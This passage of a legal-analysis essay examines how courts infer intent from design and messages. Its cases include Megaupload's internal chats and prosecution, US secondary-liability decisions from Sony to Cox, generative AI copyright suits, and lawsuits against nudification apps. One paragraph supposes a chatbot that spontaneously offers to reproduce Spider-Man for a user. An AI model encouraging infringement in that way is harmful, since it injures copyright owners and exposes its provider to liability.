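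In 2010 Megaupload responded to a suggestion for a film search function by saying it would cause trouble. This undercuts the explanation that the site lacked search because its users' files were private. On a site full of private files such as wedding videos, a film search would cause no trouble because it wouldn't find any films.

The reply is good evidence that the company knew about the films but only weak evidence that it wanted them there, since a lawyer for an honest host with a piracy problem could have given the same warning.

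Van der Kolk was more direct when he wrote to Ortmann that copyright holders would surely act if they knew how big the business was, adding, "They have no idea that we're making millions in profit every month." Plenty of companies prefer to keep their profits from potential opponents. Megaupload had publicly advertised its share of internet traffic, so it was hiding how much money that traffic made.

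### Shipping services to pirates

The most famous message in the case is a joke from a 2008 chat. Van der Kolk told Ortmann that they had a funny business and were modern-day pirates. Ortmann replied that they weren't pirates, they were "just providing shipping services to pirates", and added a smiley.

This exchange adds very little as evidence. It shows that both men knew pirates used the site, but other messages prove that better. If we take the joke literally, Ortmann was claiming to be in Lauria's position, as someone who serves criminals without being one. An engineer who handles takedown notices at an honest file host could make the same joke. The exchange also doesn't explain any of the site's features, because neither man was discussing a decision.

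Julius Bencko, the site's graphic designer, sent a duller message that is more useful as evidence. He complained to van der Kolk that the episodes of *The Sopranos* he had received were in French, and asked him to find more. Bencko was requesting particular copyrighted works and evidently expected a colleague to be able to get them.

### Selection, translation and silence

Dotcom's American lawyer, Ira Rothken, told the NZ Herald that prosecutors had picked from "petabytes of data" on the seized servers for maximum "optical impact". He was defending his client, but selection is a real problem with this kind of evidence.

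If seven people each write 50 messages every working day for six years, they will write about half a million messages. If the staff of an honest company write something that looks guilty once in every 50,000 messages, an investigator who reads everything will find about ten such lines. An investigator might therefore be nearly as likely to find ten damning quotations at an honest company as at a criminal one.

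This objection weakens some messages much more than others. Jokes about pirates are probably common wherever people deal with piracy, so finding one among half a million messages means little. But an honest company would hardly ever produce a list of payments to people it had identified as infringers, however many messages its staff wrote. The objection is therefore fairly weak against messages that record a decision or accompany an act. To judge the others, we would want to read the rest of the conversation and know whether the same people also wrote messages that favour the defence, such as orders to close an infringer's account.

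Several of the founders were native German speakers, so translation is another difficulty. At the 2015 extradition hearing, prosecutors used a chat in which, by their translation, one founder expected a judge would some day be convinced of how evil they were. The defence said the translators had left out the word for "allegedly". With that word, the line becomes a complaint that a judge might be talked into believing they were evil.

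For his affidavit, Lessig explained, the defence had asked him to presume that the factual allegations were true and to say whether they would amount to a crime. He concluded that they would not. That is an argument about the law, so it does not help to settle disputes over how to read the messages.

A company can also avoid this problem by keeping fewer written records. For years Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and the company left this setting in place even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, found that Google had failed in that duty. He let the jury infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. In the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company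 in 2024 for training employees to avoid creating evidence that could hurt it, but he imposed no sanction.

Donato's remedy works only when a company has destroyed something it had to keep. If managers discuss sensitive matters only in person, there is no destroyed record to draw an inference from. Megaupload's founders discussed such matters freely in writing, but a more disciplined company with the same aims might have left no evidence more damaging than a removal tool and well-drafted terms of use.

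The incentive also works against honest companies. An employee who investigates abuse and reports that most of the popular files are pirated creates evidence that the company knew, while one who never looks creates none unless an accuser can prove wilful blindness. The absence of bad messages is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and a company's own abuse reports can count unfairly against it if nobody considers how it responded to them.

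### What the New Zealand courts decided

Police arrested Dotcom, Ortmann, van der Kolk and Finn Batato, the marketing director, in New Zealand in January 2012, and the United States asked for their extradition that year. In its *Rebuttal Memorandum* (2013), Megaupload asked the court in Virginia to dismiss the charges against the company without prejudice, meaning that prosecutors could bring them again, because after more than a year the government had still not properly served it. This dispute was procedural and did not involve the messages.

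Only one of the seven men has been convicted in the United States. Andrus Nomm, a programmer, was arrested in the Netherlands, agreed to go to the US and pleaded guilty in 2015. He received a year and a day in prison. There was no trial, so his case did not test the evidence against the others.

In a New Zealand extradition case, a court first decides whether a person is eligible for surrender, and the Minister of Justice then decides whether to surrender him. The court stage took more than eight years. A District Court judge found the four men eligible on all 13 counts in December 2015, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal upheld that result.

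In November 2020, in *Mathias Ortmann and Others v United States of America and Another*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand allowed extradition on 12 of the 13 counts, subject to some remaining procedural challenges. The exception was conspiracy to launder money, for which the judges found no matching New Zealand offence.

The judges asked whether the conduct prosecutors alleged would also be a crime in New Zealand, and whether the United States had produced evidence that would prove the matching offence "if accepted". They did not decide whether the founders had done it. Under this prima facie standard, the prosecution's reading of an ambiguous email is enough if a jury could accept it and it would prove the offence. The judge leaves the choice between that reading and the defence's to a jury.

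To match the main copyright counts to New Zealand law, the judges relied on a statute that punishes people for knowingly dealing in infringing copies. They therefore did not need to find that anyone had designed the site for piracy.

Austin, in *Letter from New Zealand*, draws attention to an unusual part of the ruling. The Supreme Court required the United States to show, as part of its case, that New Zealand's own copyright safe harbour did not protect the men, whereas the American statute only limits the remedies against a service. Austin, a law professor who had consulted for New Zealand's Crown Law Office on the litigation, doubts that this will change many results, because the facts that take a company outside the safe harbour are mostly the same ones that make it liable. He also stresses that the ruling did not finally determine criminality, and that US courts would decide all the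 facts after an extradition.

### Two founders plead guilty

The strongest evidence of purpose came in 2022, ten years after the indictment, when two of the men who had written the messages, Ortmann and van der Kolk, offered to plead guilty in New Zealand and to help prosecute Dotcom. The United States gave up its request to extradite them.

The co-defendants pleaded guilty to conspiring to cause loss by deception, conspiring to dishonestly obtain documents, and two charges of taking part in an organised criminal group. According to *Dotcom co-defendants sentenced 11 years after arrest* (Longdill, 2023), the case against them was that the overwhelming majority of Megaupload's traffic was copyrighted material that users had no right to share. The judge assessed their overall culpability as high.

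According to *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026), a New Zealand Court of Appeal decision, the two men in return let the US have computers and other devices that police had seized from them in 2012. Litigation and encryption had until then kept investigators from analysing the devices. The men also agreed to swear to a summary of facts. According to that summary, they had designed and run Megaupload to defraud copyright owners for profit, and its image as a neutral file host that acted responsibly on complaints was a "cover story" and part of the deception.

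Testimony from Ortmann and van der Kolk supplies what an argument from design usually lacks, because they can say what they wanted. Van der Kolk can explain why he proposed paying for DVD rips, and Ortmann can tell a jury how serious he was in his remark about shipping services to pirates. Their account also covers the Abuse Tool, where the central question was whether the company misled copyright owners about what it had removed.

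Ortmann and van der Kolk had strong reasons to give this account, however. The judge started from ten and a half years in prison for Ortmann and ten for van der Kolk, then took off 75 percent, which left Ortmann with two years and seven months and van der Kolk with two years and six months. The reduction was for their help to the Americans, their guilty pleas, their prospects of rehabilitation and the money they gave up, which their lawyers expected to exceed NZ$10 million. If they had tried to withdraw their pleas, New Zealand police would probably have dropped the local charges and the extradition case would have resumed.

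The weight of the pleas as evidence depends on how likely an innocent man in the defendants' position would have been to sign the same statement. After ten years of litigation, and facing a possible American prison sentence, he might well have been tempted. But he would also have had to swear that his own business was a fraud, surrender his overseas money and expect to repeat the story under cross-examination. The pleas are therefore considerably more likely if the statement is true, though they are weaker evidence than the same confession would have been without a plea bargain.

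The seized devices may prove more useful than the testimony. A plea bargain made in 2022 cannot have influenced messages from before 2012, and those messages could support or contradict what the two men now say.

None of this is a trial verdict on Megaupload. The court convicted two people on facts they had agreed with the prosecution, so nobody cross-examined them or argued for an innocent reading of the emails. Dotcom was not a party to the agreement and denies the charges. In his later appeal, his lawyer called the pair's evidence that he was the leader self-serving. Batato never had a trial either. The US withdrew its extradition request for him in 2021 because he was terminally ill, and he died the following year.

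### The order to surrender Dotcom

In July 2023, a few weeks after the two men were sentenced, Dotcom asked the police to charge him in New Zealand as well. They refused. He was not offering to plead guilty, so charging him would have meant a full trial based on a huge American investigation, and the United States had not agreed to drop its extradition request.

The Minister of Justice ordered Dotcom's surrender on 12 August 2024. An American sentencing expert had advised the minister that Dotcom could face 30 to 150 years if convicted. The minister thought 12 to 15 years likely in New Zealand. The 150-year figure is the sum of the maximum sentences on all 12 counts. The five wire fraud counts account for 100 of those years, so what the company told copyright owners about its removals could affect his punishment more than the copyright offences.

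The High Court upheld the order in September 2025, and the Court of Appeal of New Zealand dismissed Dotcom's appeal on 1 July 2026. The judges considered his likely sentence in the US and how differently he had been treated from his two former colleagues. They thought the difference was justified, partly because he was the alleged ringleader and partly because the US still wanted him. They did not decide what the messages meant, as they had no reason to.

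Dotcom had also argued on X that the US Supreme Court's *Cox* decision of March 2026, which narrowed contributory liability, invalidated every count of the indictment. Complete Music Update's *Kim Dotcom extradition battle continues as New Zealand courts dismiss latest appeal* (2026) gives the likely reply that inducement still creates liability after *Cox*, and that prosecutors accuse Megaupload of inducing infringement by paying uploaders. If that is right, the reward lists of 2007 have become more important, since they are among the best evidence that the company encouraged people it knew to be infringing.

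Dotcom asked for an adjournment the day before the appeal hearing in April 2026 and blamed the timing on the release of *Cox*. The judges called this explanation misleading because his posts showed he had known about the decision since 27 March (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *One more appeal to go for Dotcom*). They increased the costs he had to pay for the application by half.

Dotcom has since applied for permission to appeal to New Zealand's Supreme Court. The case, listed on the Courts of New Zealand website as *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026), had no published result by mid-August 2026.

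## Grokster, Smith and Wesson, and Cox: when US courts accept design as proof of intent

Dotcom's claim that *Cox* invalidates the indictment draws on four decades of US Supreme Court decisions about companies whose customers broke the law. Plaintiffs usually pointed to how a product worked and how much its maker knew, and they usually lost. The main exception is *Grokster*, a 2005 case in which file-sharing software companies had sought customers who wanted to infringe copyright.

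### A recorder with lawful uses

Sony's Betamax was a home video recorder. Its owners could record a television programme and watch it later, or copy programmes and sell the tapes. Copyright owners sued, and a lower court held Sony liable because it considered infringement the machine's major or most conspicuous use.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that selling the Betamax to the public was not contributory infringement because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later at home, for example, was lawful. The Court found no precedent in copyright law for holding Sony liable merely because it could have guessed that some buyers would infringe.

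The Sony ruling limits what a court may infer from the product alone. A Betamax can copy any programme, including films for a pirate, so selling it is almost no evidence of what Sony wanted pirates to do. Courts may still consider other evidence. If Sony's managers had told retailers to recommend the machine to people who sold bootleg tapes, the copyright owners would have had a much stronger case, even though the recorder was the same.

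The Supreme Court has never set a percentage at which lawful use becomes "substantial". The word "capable" suggests that a product's potential uses count as well as its current ones, so a plaintiff who proves that most customers infringe may still lose.

### Courting Napster's users

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The companies disputed the figure but conceded that most downloads infringed copyright. No central server handled the files, so the companies could not see who was copying what, and two lower courts ruled for them without a trial.

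The Supreme Court unanimously set that result aside in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, reproduced on FindLaw). It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses. A plaintiff has to prove that purpose through the distributor's clear statements or other affirmative steps.

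The best evidence concerned Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program so that it could collect the email addresses of Napster's users and offer them its own software, Morpheus. One executive wrote that if a court shut Napster down, "we will be positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users". A proposed advertisement warned that Napster would soon charge a fee, unless the courts closed it first, and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" StreamCast's chief technology officer wanted the company to be sued, as the best way to get in the news. There was less evidence against Grokster. The company put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and it sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted works.

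Recruiting the customers of a service that a court may be about to close for infringement is strong evidence of intent, because an honest file-transfer company has little reason to pursue those customers in particular. *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling* (2005), on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that in theory almost any company whose product people can use to infringe might be serving a known demand for infringement, but said courts were unlikely to see this pattern often.

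The justices also gave some weight to the fact that neither company had tried to build a filter and that both sold advertising. The companies earned more when more people used the software, and most of that use was infringing. Prosecutors made similar points about Megaupload's advertisements and its failure to look for pirated files.

But the Court limited what these facts could prove. According to the decision's official summary, the advertising model "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent". In a footnote, the justices added that a company's failure to take steps against infringement could not alone make it liable. A small software company may have no filter because filters are expensive or nobody thought of one.

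Such facts can still support stronger evidence. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help it monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it suspected of monitoring its networks. A company that merely couldn't afford a filter would have had less reason to do either.

The Supreme Court sent the case back without itself finding the companies liable. The trial court then found that StreamCast had induced infringement, according to *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* on Wendy Seltzer's website.

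### Social networks and gun makers

Outside copyright, people who sue a company over its customers' crimes often have to prove that the company aided and abetted those crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs sued social media companies over an attack by the terrorist group ISIS. They alleged that the companies had carried ISIS propaganda, promoted it through their algorithms, and removed too little of it.

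The Supreme Court rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation, and the complaint did not allege that ISIS received any "special treatment". A program that matches every kind of video with likely viewers will do the same for propaganda, so using one does not show that anyone wanted the propaganda to spread. The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, but such passive help, so remote from the attack, was not enough for liability.

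Two years later the justices applied the same principles to physical products. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains that Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a distributor. A federal statute shields the gun industry from most suits over other people's crimes, so Mexico tried to get past it by alleging that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers.

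Mexico's complaint in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) was partly about design. It alleged that gun makers produced military-style rifles that the drug cartels wanted, sold pistols with Spanish names or images from Mexican history, such as one called the Emiliano Zapata, and had not developed serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, was not persuaded. She wrote that the rifles were widely legal and many ordinary people bought them. The pistols might appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartel members, and federal law did not require tamper-proof serial numbers.

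A gun's name is a better clue than its firing mechanism to which buyers the company had in mind, because a name only identifies the gun and attracts buyers. But many people besides cartel members might want a pistol named after a revolutionary hero, so the name proves very little without a memo about the intended buyers. The Court had no such memo to consider because it was judging only a complaint.

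The allegations about dealers were too general. The justices had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales or allege that the makers treated lawbreaking dealers differently from honest ones. Direct Sales, by contrast, knew which doctor was ordering its morphine. For an accusation as broad as Mexico's, the Court required "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", a standard that indifference did not meet.

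In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Mexico "merely faults the industry writ large" for practices that lawmakers had declined to prohibit (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Any argument from design against a whole industry has this weakness. If every maker sells the same kind of rifle, a court cannot use the rifle's design to distinguish a maker that wants the cartels' business from one that doesn't care who its customers are.

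### Inducement and tailored services

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. Cox warned subscribers, then suspended their service, and could disconnect them permanently after 13 notices.

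Sony pointed out that Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying. It also cited statements in which Cox employees complained about the notices and showed they were unwilling to lose revenue by acting on them. Cox answered that its system had ended 98 percent of the infringement the notices identified. Both sides' figures could be right if most subscribers stopped after a warning or two and Cox was lenient with those who persisted.

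A jury awarded $1 billion. But under the two-part test the U.S. Supreme Court applied in March 2026, it did not matter which description of Cox was fairer.

Inducement requires specific acts of encouragement. Sony had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, and Cox's warnings discouraged it. In his majority opinion, Justice Thomas mentioned the employees' statements when recounting the facts but did not return to them. Evidently, proof that a company tolerated infringement for money is not enough to show that it encouraged infringement.

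Internet access was not a tailored service either, because it has many substantial lawful uses. But the opinion is less clear about design than its definition of a tailored service suggests. The definition concerns what people can do with a service, while other passages concern what its makers built it for. Thomas wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", and he compared his rule with patent law, which covers products "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement.

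The difference matters for services with mixed uses, such as a file host that adds a tool only pirates want to an otherwise useful product. Under the definition, the host is safe because the product still has lawful uses. If courts instead ask whether the host adapted its product to infringement, the tool could be enough to make it liable. Justice Sotomayor assumed that even under the majority's view, a provider might be liable if it designed its service to facilitate infringement. The narrower reading fits the definition better, but the opinion leaves plaintiffs some room to argue for the broader one.

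Thomas kept both routes narrow because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and Congress ordinarily writes that kind of liability into a statute when it wants to impose it. The lower court had held that supplying a product to someone the supplier knows is using it to infringe was enough for liability. Thomas replied that liability cannot rest only on knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it.

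### Sotomayor's alternative

Sotomayor preferred aiding-and-abetting law because she thought *Grokster* had left room for other kinds of fault. Under the common law, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it may be liable for the shooting, even without wanting anyone to get hurt.

Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. It could learn from a notice that someone had infringed over a household's connection, but not whether that person was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Other connections served universities, hospitals or smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own. Sotomayor concluded that Cox was at most indifferent to what people did over its connections, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

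She illustrated the majority's rule with a customer who asks for an internet connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under *Cox*, the company can sell him one without risk. She also argued that the majority had made the copyright safe harbour pointless, since access providers no longer face any realistic liability. Thomas answered that the safe harbour only creates defences, and that the statute forbids courts from counting a provider's failure to qualify for it against the provider's other defences. His reading of the statute is convincing, but it does not answer her objection about incentives. Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule.

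Commentators disagreed as well. Techdirt welcomed the decision as protecting the internet. Ochoa (2026) wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemed to reject the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* argued that the opinion gave lower courts too little guidance and that its simple rule might be complicated to apply.

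Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photography company's claims against X, formerly Twitter, proceed. The company had sent X more than 100 infringement notices and alleged that X did nothing. The judge reasoned that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) provisionally takes the ruling to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement.

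That is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion. A company that ignores every notice probably cares less about infringement than one that sends warnings, but doing nothing is not a specific act of encouragement. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that another court held in *Lee v. SBS*, a case about karaoke machines on eBay, that knowingly leaving listings up was not inducement. The facts were easier for eBay, because it had apparently acted on the notices it received and the plaintiff wanted it to stop the listings from coming back. Even so, the ruling is closer to Thomas's opinion.

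### Megaupload under the *Cox* test

A film studio suing Megaupload under *Cox* would probably fail to prove that the site was a tailored service. Even if most of the traffic was pirated, the studio would have to show that storing and sending lawful files was not a substantial use of the site.

Inducement is a better argument, because paying an uploader after van der Kolk had noted their pirated films is a specific act of encouragement. A studio relying only on the published terms of the rewards scheme would need to prove which uploads the company meant to attract.

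Most of the other allegations show only that Megaupload knew about infringement. These include the films left up after the search warrant, the edited Top 100 and the joke about shipping services to pirates. Dotcom's email about lost revenue also shows a financial motive, but Cox won even though its employees had put revenue ahead of acting on complaints.

The Abuse Tool is harder to classify as inducement. If Megaupload lied to copyright owners about what the tool removed, it did more than tolerate piracy. But inducement means encouraging users, and Megaupload told this lie to the owners. A studio could use the lie to show why the company paid its uploaders, but to win it would still have to prove the payments or some other act of encouragement. *Cox* therefore limits how a civil plaintiff can use what may be the best evidence of the founders' aims.

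Thomas kept contributory liability narrow because Congress had not written it into the Copyright Act. A criminal court would face a different question, because Congress has enacted a general statute for federal crimes that punishes anyone who aids, abets or induces an offence as if that person had committed it. Prosecutors could therefore argue for something closer to Sotomayor's approach, under which the Abuse Tool would count fully and a jury would consider all the evidence of whether the founders acted to make the infringement succeed.

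The defence would argue, as Lessig did, that Congress never made it a crime to contribute to other people's infringement, and the majority's reluctance to extend liability somewhat supports this argument. But *Cox* has little to do with the wire fraud counts, which concern what the company told copyright owners, or with any infringing files the founders uploaded themselves. Dotcom may have an argument against some of the copyright counts, but his claim that the decision invalidates every count goes too far.

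### Generative AI after *Cox*

A general-purpose AI model can write a letter, translate a contract or draw an original picture, and it may also reproduce a newspaper article or a film character. Under *Cox*, it resembles the Betamax. A copyright owner will rarely be able to show that the model as a whole has no substantial lawful use, so the owner will usually have to argue that the provider encouraged infringement.

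This has already changed the litigation over ChatGPT. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers' contributory infringement claims against OpenAI proceed, relying partly on more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing outputs and on "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). That evidence shows that OpenAI knew or should have known what its users were doing, but not that it encouraged them.

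After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Times gave up the claim without opposing the request. In August 2026 Judge Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Since the newspapers had conceded, he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. The concession is still informative, because the newspapers had every reason to keep a claim they thought they could win.

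Plaintiffs have done better when they could point to something more specific than a model's abilities. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over scripts that the chipmaker allegedly gave customers with its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. The scripts downloaded and prepared The Pile, a training dataset that included about 196,640 books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that the framework was a general-purpose platform with substantial legitimate uses, and that the authors were really complaining about what the company knew and failed to do.

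On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim proceed on both routes. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that he considered the scripts separately from the framework. The authors alleged that the scripts served only to speed up infringement, which could make them a tailored service. He also held that distributing such code could be inducement without advertising, since advertising is only one example of an inducing act.

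Much depends on whether courts should judge the component or the whole product. A company could protect a piracy tool by bundling it with useful software if courts always judged the whole. But if plaintiffs could isolate any component, they could probably find something incriminating in most large products, and *Sony* would protect very little. Courts could reasonably judge the scripts separately because somebody wrote them for one particular job.

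It is less clear whether that job was always unlawful. NVIDIA says it trained one of its own models on parts of The Pile other than the books. If those parts are lawful to use, a customer might also want the scripts for them. The judge had to accept the authors' allegations at this stage, so the claim may still fail once the evidence is examined.

A similar argument could apply to features of an image generator. If the company has no licence for a studio's character, a button labelled with that character's name has far fewer lawful uses than a button that draws "a superhero". Someone at the company also had to decide to add the character's button.

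### What a provider advertises

The clearest AI example of inducement so far involves MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that MiniMax marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", advertised it with generated pictures of the studios' superheroes, and paid Instagram users to promote it with more such pictures. According to Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

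On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged affirmative steps to induce infringement through targeted advertising, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports. If MiniMax only wanted to demonstrate the quality of its pictures, it could have used characters of its own. By using Spider-Man, it told customers that they could generate pictures of him. The advertisements are much better evidence of intent than the model's ability to draw him, which may come from training on a vast number of pictures without anyone caring about this character in particular.

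Midjourney, another image generator that the studios are suing, is a harder case. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on their contributory infringement claim, arguing that it had neither displayed copyrighted material nor encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. Midjourney answered on 25 August that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and other people's actions, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Both sides accept that encouraging infringement is unlawful, but they dispute whether Midjourney did so.

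AI also raises a problem that tape recorders did not, because a chatbot can itself encourage infringement. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a friendly hero who climbs walls, and the model offers to make him look exactly like Spider-Man. If the provider instructed the model to make such offers, it has encouraged infringement just as it would by advertising. If the model learned to make them in training and nobody at the company noticed, the user receives the same encouragement, but nobody intended it. Since *Cox* requires intent, the offer alone should not be enough to make the provider liable. A plaintiff would want the model's instructions, the company's tests and its messages from when staff first learned of the offers. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn't Stop It* similarly expects plaintiffs to focus their demands for evidence on companies' communications.

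### The limits of *Cox* for AI

Copyright owners may not always need to prove what an AI provider intended. Megaupload stored films that its users had uploaded, but MiniMax's Hailuo produces the picture itself. The studios therefore accuse MiniMax of infringing their copyrights directly as well as through its users, and Judge Blumenfeld let both claims proceed. If courts decide that the provider makes the copy, it can be liable for direct infringement, which does not require intent in a civil case. A provider would then have a strong reason to filter its outputs, even though *Cox* does not make it liable for failing to do so.

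*Cox* is also a copyright decision, so the two-part test does not apply when people use an AI model for fraud or violence. A plaintiff who alleges aiding and abetting in such a case has to satisfy *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. Under those decisions, a model's general usefulness to criminals proves little, but how much the company knew about the particular wrong matters. Cox could not tell which person in a household had infringed, but an AI provider that stores its users' conversations may know which account asked for help, what for, and what the model answered.

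## Tools with one main use: nudification apps and the Rytr case

A chatbot or a file host has so many uses that it is hard to tell much from its design about what its makers want. When an AI product has a much narrower use, an accuser can argue that its makers must have wanted it used that way. In 2024 US authorities argued along these lines against nudification apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and against Rytr, a writing tool with a function for drafting customer reviews. Several nudification sites have since closed or settled, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, withdrew its order against Rytr after a year.

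### What the nudification sites sold

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudification websites. The sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the city attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024).

The city alleged that such sites exploit open-source image models, which anyone can download and retrain. People had retrained some of these models on pornography until they were good at replacing a clothed body with a naked one while keeping the face. A site's owner had to choose a model that could do this and build a page around it, so it is hard to claim that nobody decided on the feature.

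The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) describes the sites one by one. Visitors to Drawnudes.io saw the question "Have someone to undress?" A company called Briver promised that its site could "Nudify Anyone in Seconds". The owner of Undressai.com wrote "Imagine wasting time taking her out on dates" and recommended using the site to get nudes of her instead.

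Most of the sites made a few images for free and then sold credits for more. Undressing.io showed a blurred nude for free and charged to remove the blur. Several others showed the woman in a bikini or lingerie for free and charged to show her naked. These owners charged for the nudity itself, so they evidently knew what their customers wanted. Megaupload, by contrast, earned advertising money from every download, lawful or not.

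Most of the sites also told users to get the consent of the person in the photograph, but the city alleged that none of them checked. A missing check is weak evidence by itself, since ordinary photo editors don't ask for proof of consent either. But a promise to undress "anyone" tells customers that consent doesn't matter, and a line in the terms of use does little to correct that.

Several owners also allegedly failed to use available technology to detect photographs of children. According to the city, other sites produced nudes only of adults, so some kind of check was probably feasible. This failure is better evidence of indifference than of a wish to attract people who abuse children. However, one site, Xnude.ai, invited users to "pick age" for their fake nude, which would be much worse if the choices included ages under 18.

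### The few lawful customers

A nudification app guesses what is under a person's clothes, so it is mainly useful to people who can't get a real nude picture of that person. It has some conceivable lawful uses. An adult could upload a picture of herself, though she could take a nude picture instead, or a performer could sell the right to make nudes from her photographs.

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudification apps in February 2026 because "this functionality serves no good purpose". That claim is slightly too strong, but lawful demand must be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of visits to these apps.

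A company accused over a feature can normally answer that it keeps the feature for honest customers, but a nudification site has almost none. Those few could prove without much trouble that the person pictured had consented, so a company that wanted only their business would have asked for proof. The combination of this function, no consent check and a slogan about undressing anyone therefore has a very high likelihood ratio as evidence that the company intends non-consensual use.

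Two of the defendants, Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov, ran a site called Pornx.ai, which advertised that users could create their own AI pornography and also had an "Undress" feature. In or after May 2024 they moved that feature to a new site, Xnude.ai, and assured users that the functions and prices would stay the same. Pornography of invented adults is generally legal, so a court that judged whole products would have found more lawful use on the old site than on the new one, even though the feature did the same thing on both. This is a good reason to judge a component separately, as the judge did with NVIDIA's dataset scripts, when its makers can sell it separately.

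### How the lawsuit has gone

The city sued under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. It alleged that the owners had themselves created and distributed the images, or had aided and abetted their users. A site's own software makes the picture and delivers it, so the city could accuse the owners directly, much as the film studios accused MiniMax. The city also alleged that the practice was unfair because its harm greatly outweighed any benefit. That claim depends less on the owners' purpose because it compares consequences.

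Briver settled first. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction against running such websites, and a court approved the agreement on 30 May 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The city had asked for $2,500 per violation, so the payment equals the penalty it sought for 40 violations. Briver's two sites had drawn about 5.5 million visits in six months.

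By then ten nudification sites were offline or inaccessible in California, partly because some companies that register web addresses had cooperated with the city. Mantzarlis put the number at eleven in February 2026. A second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three others. A court can grant these when a defendant does not respond. Chiu's office was still trying to serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu, with the lawsuit.

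Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had predicted something like this when Chiu filed the case. She told Fortune (2024) that he faced an "uphill battle" because so many defendants were abroad, but might win by default and obtain orders against the sites' web hosts and payment processors.

The suit has been fairly effective at closing websites, but it has not tested the design evidence, because settlements and defaults don't require a judge to weigh the city's interpretation of a site's design against an innocent one. An owner's failure to appear is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a foreign owner may think it cheaper to abandon a website than to defend it in California.

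### Two ways to break the EU ban

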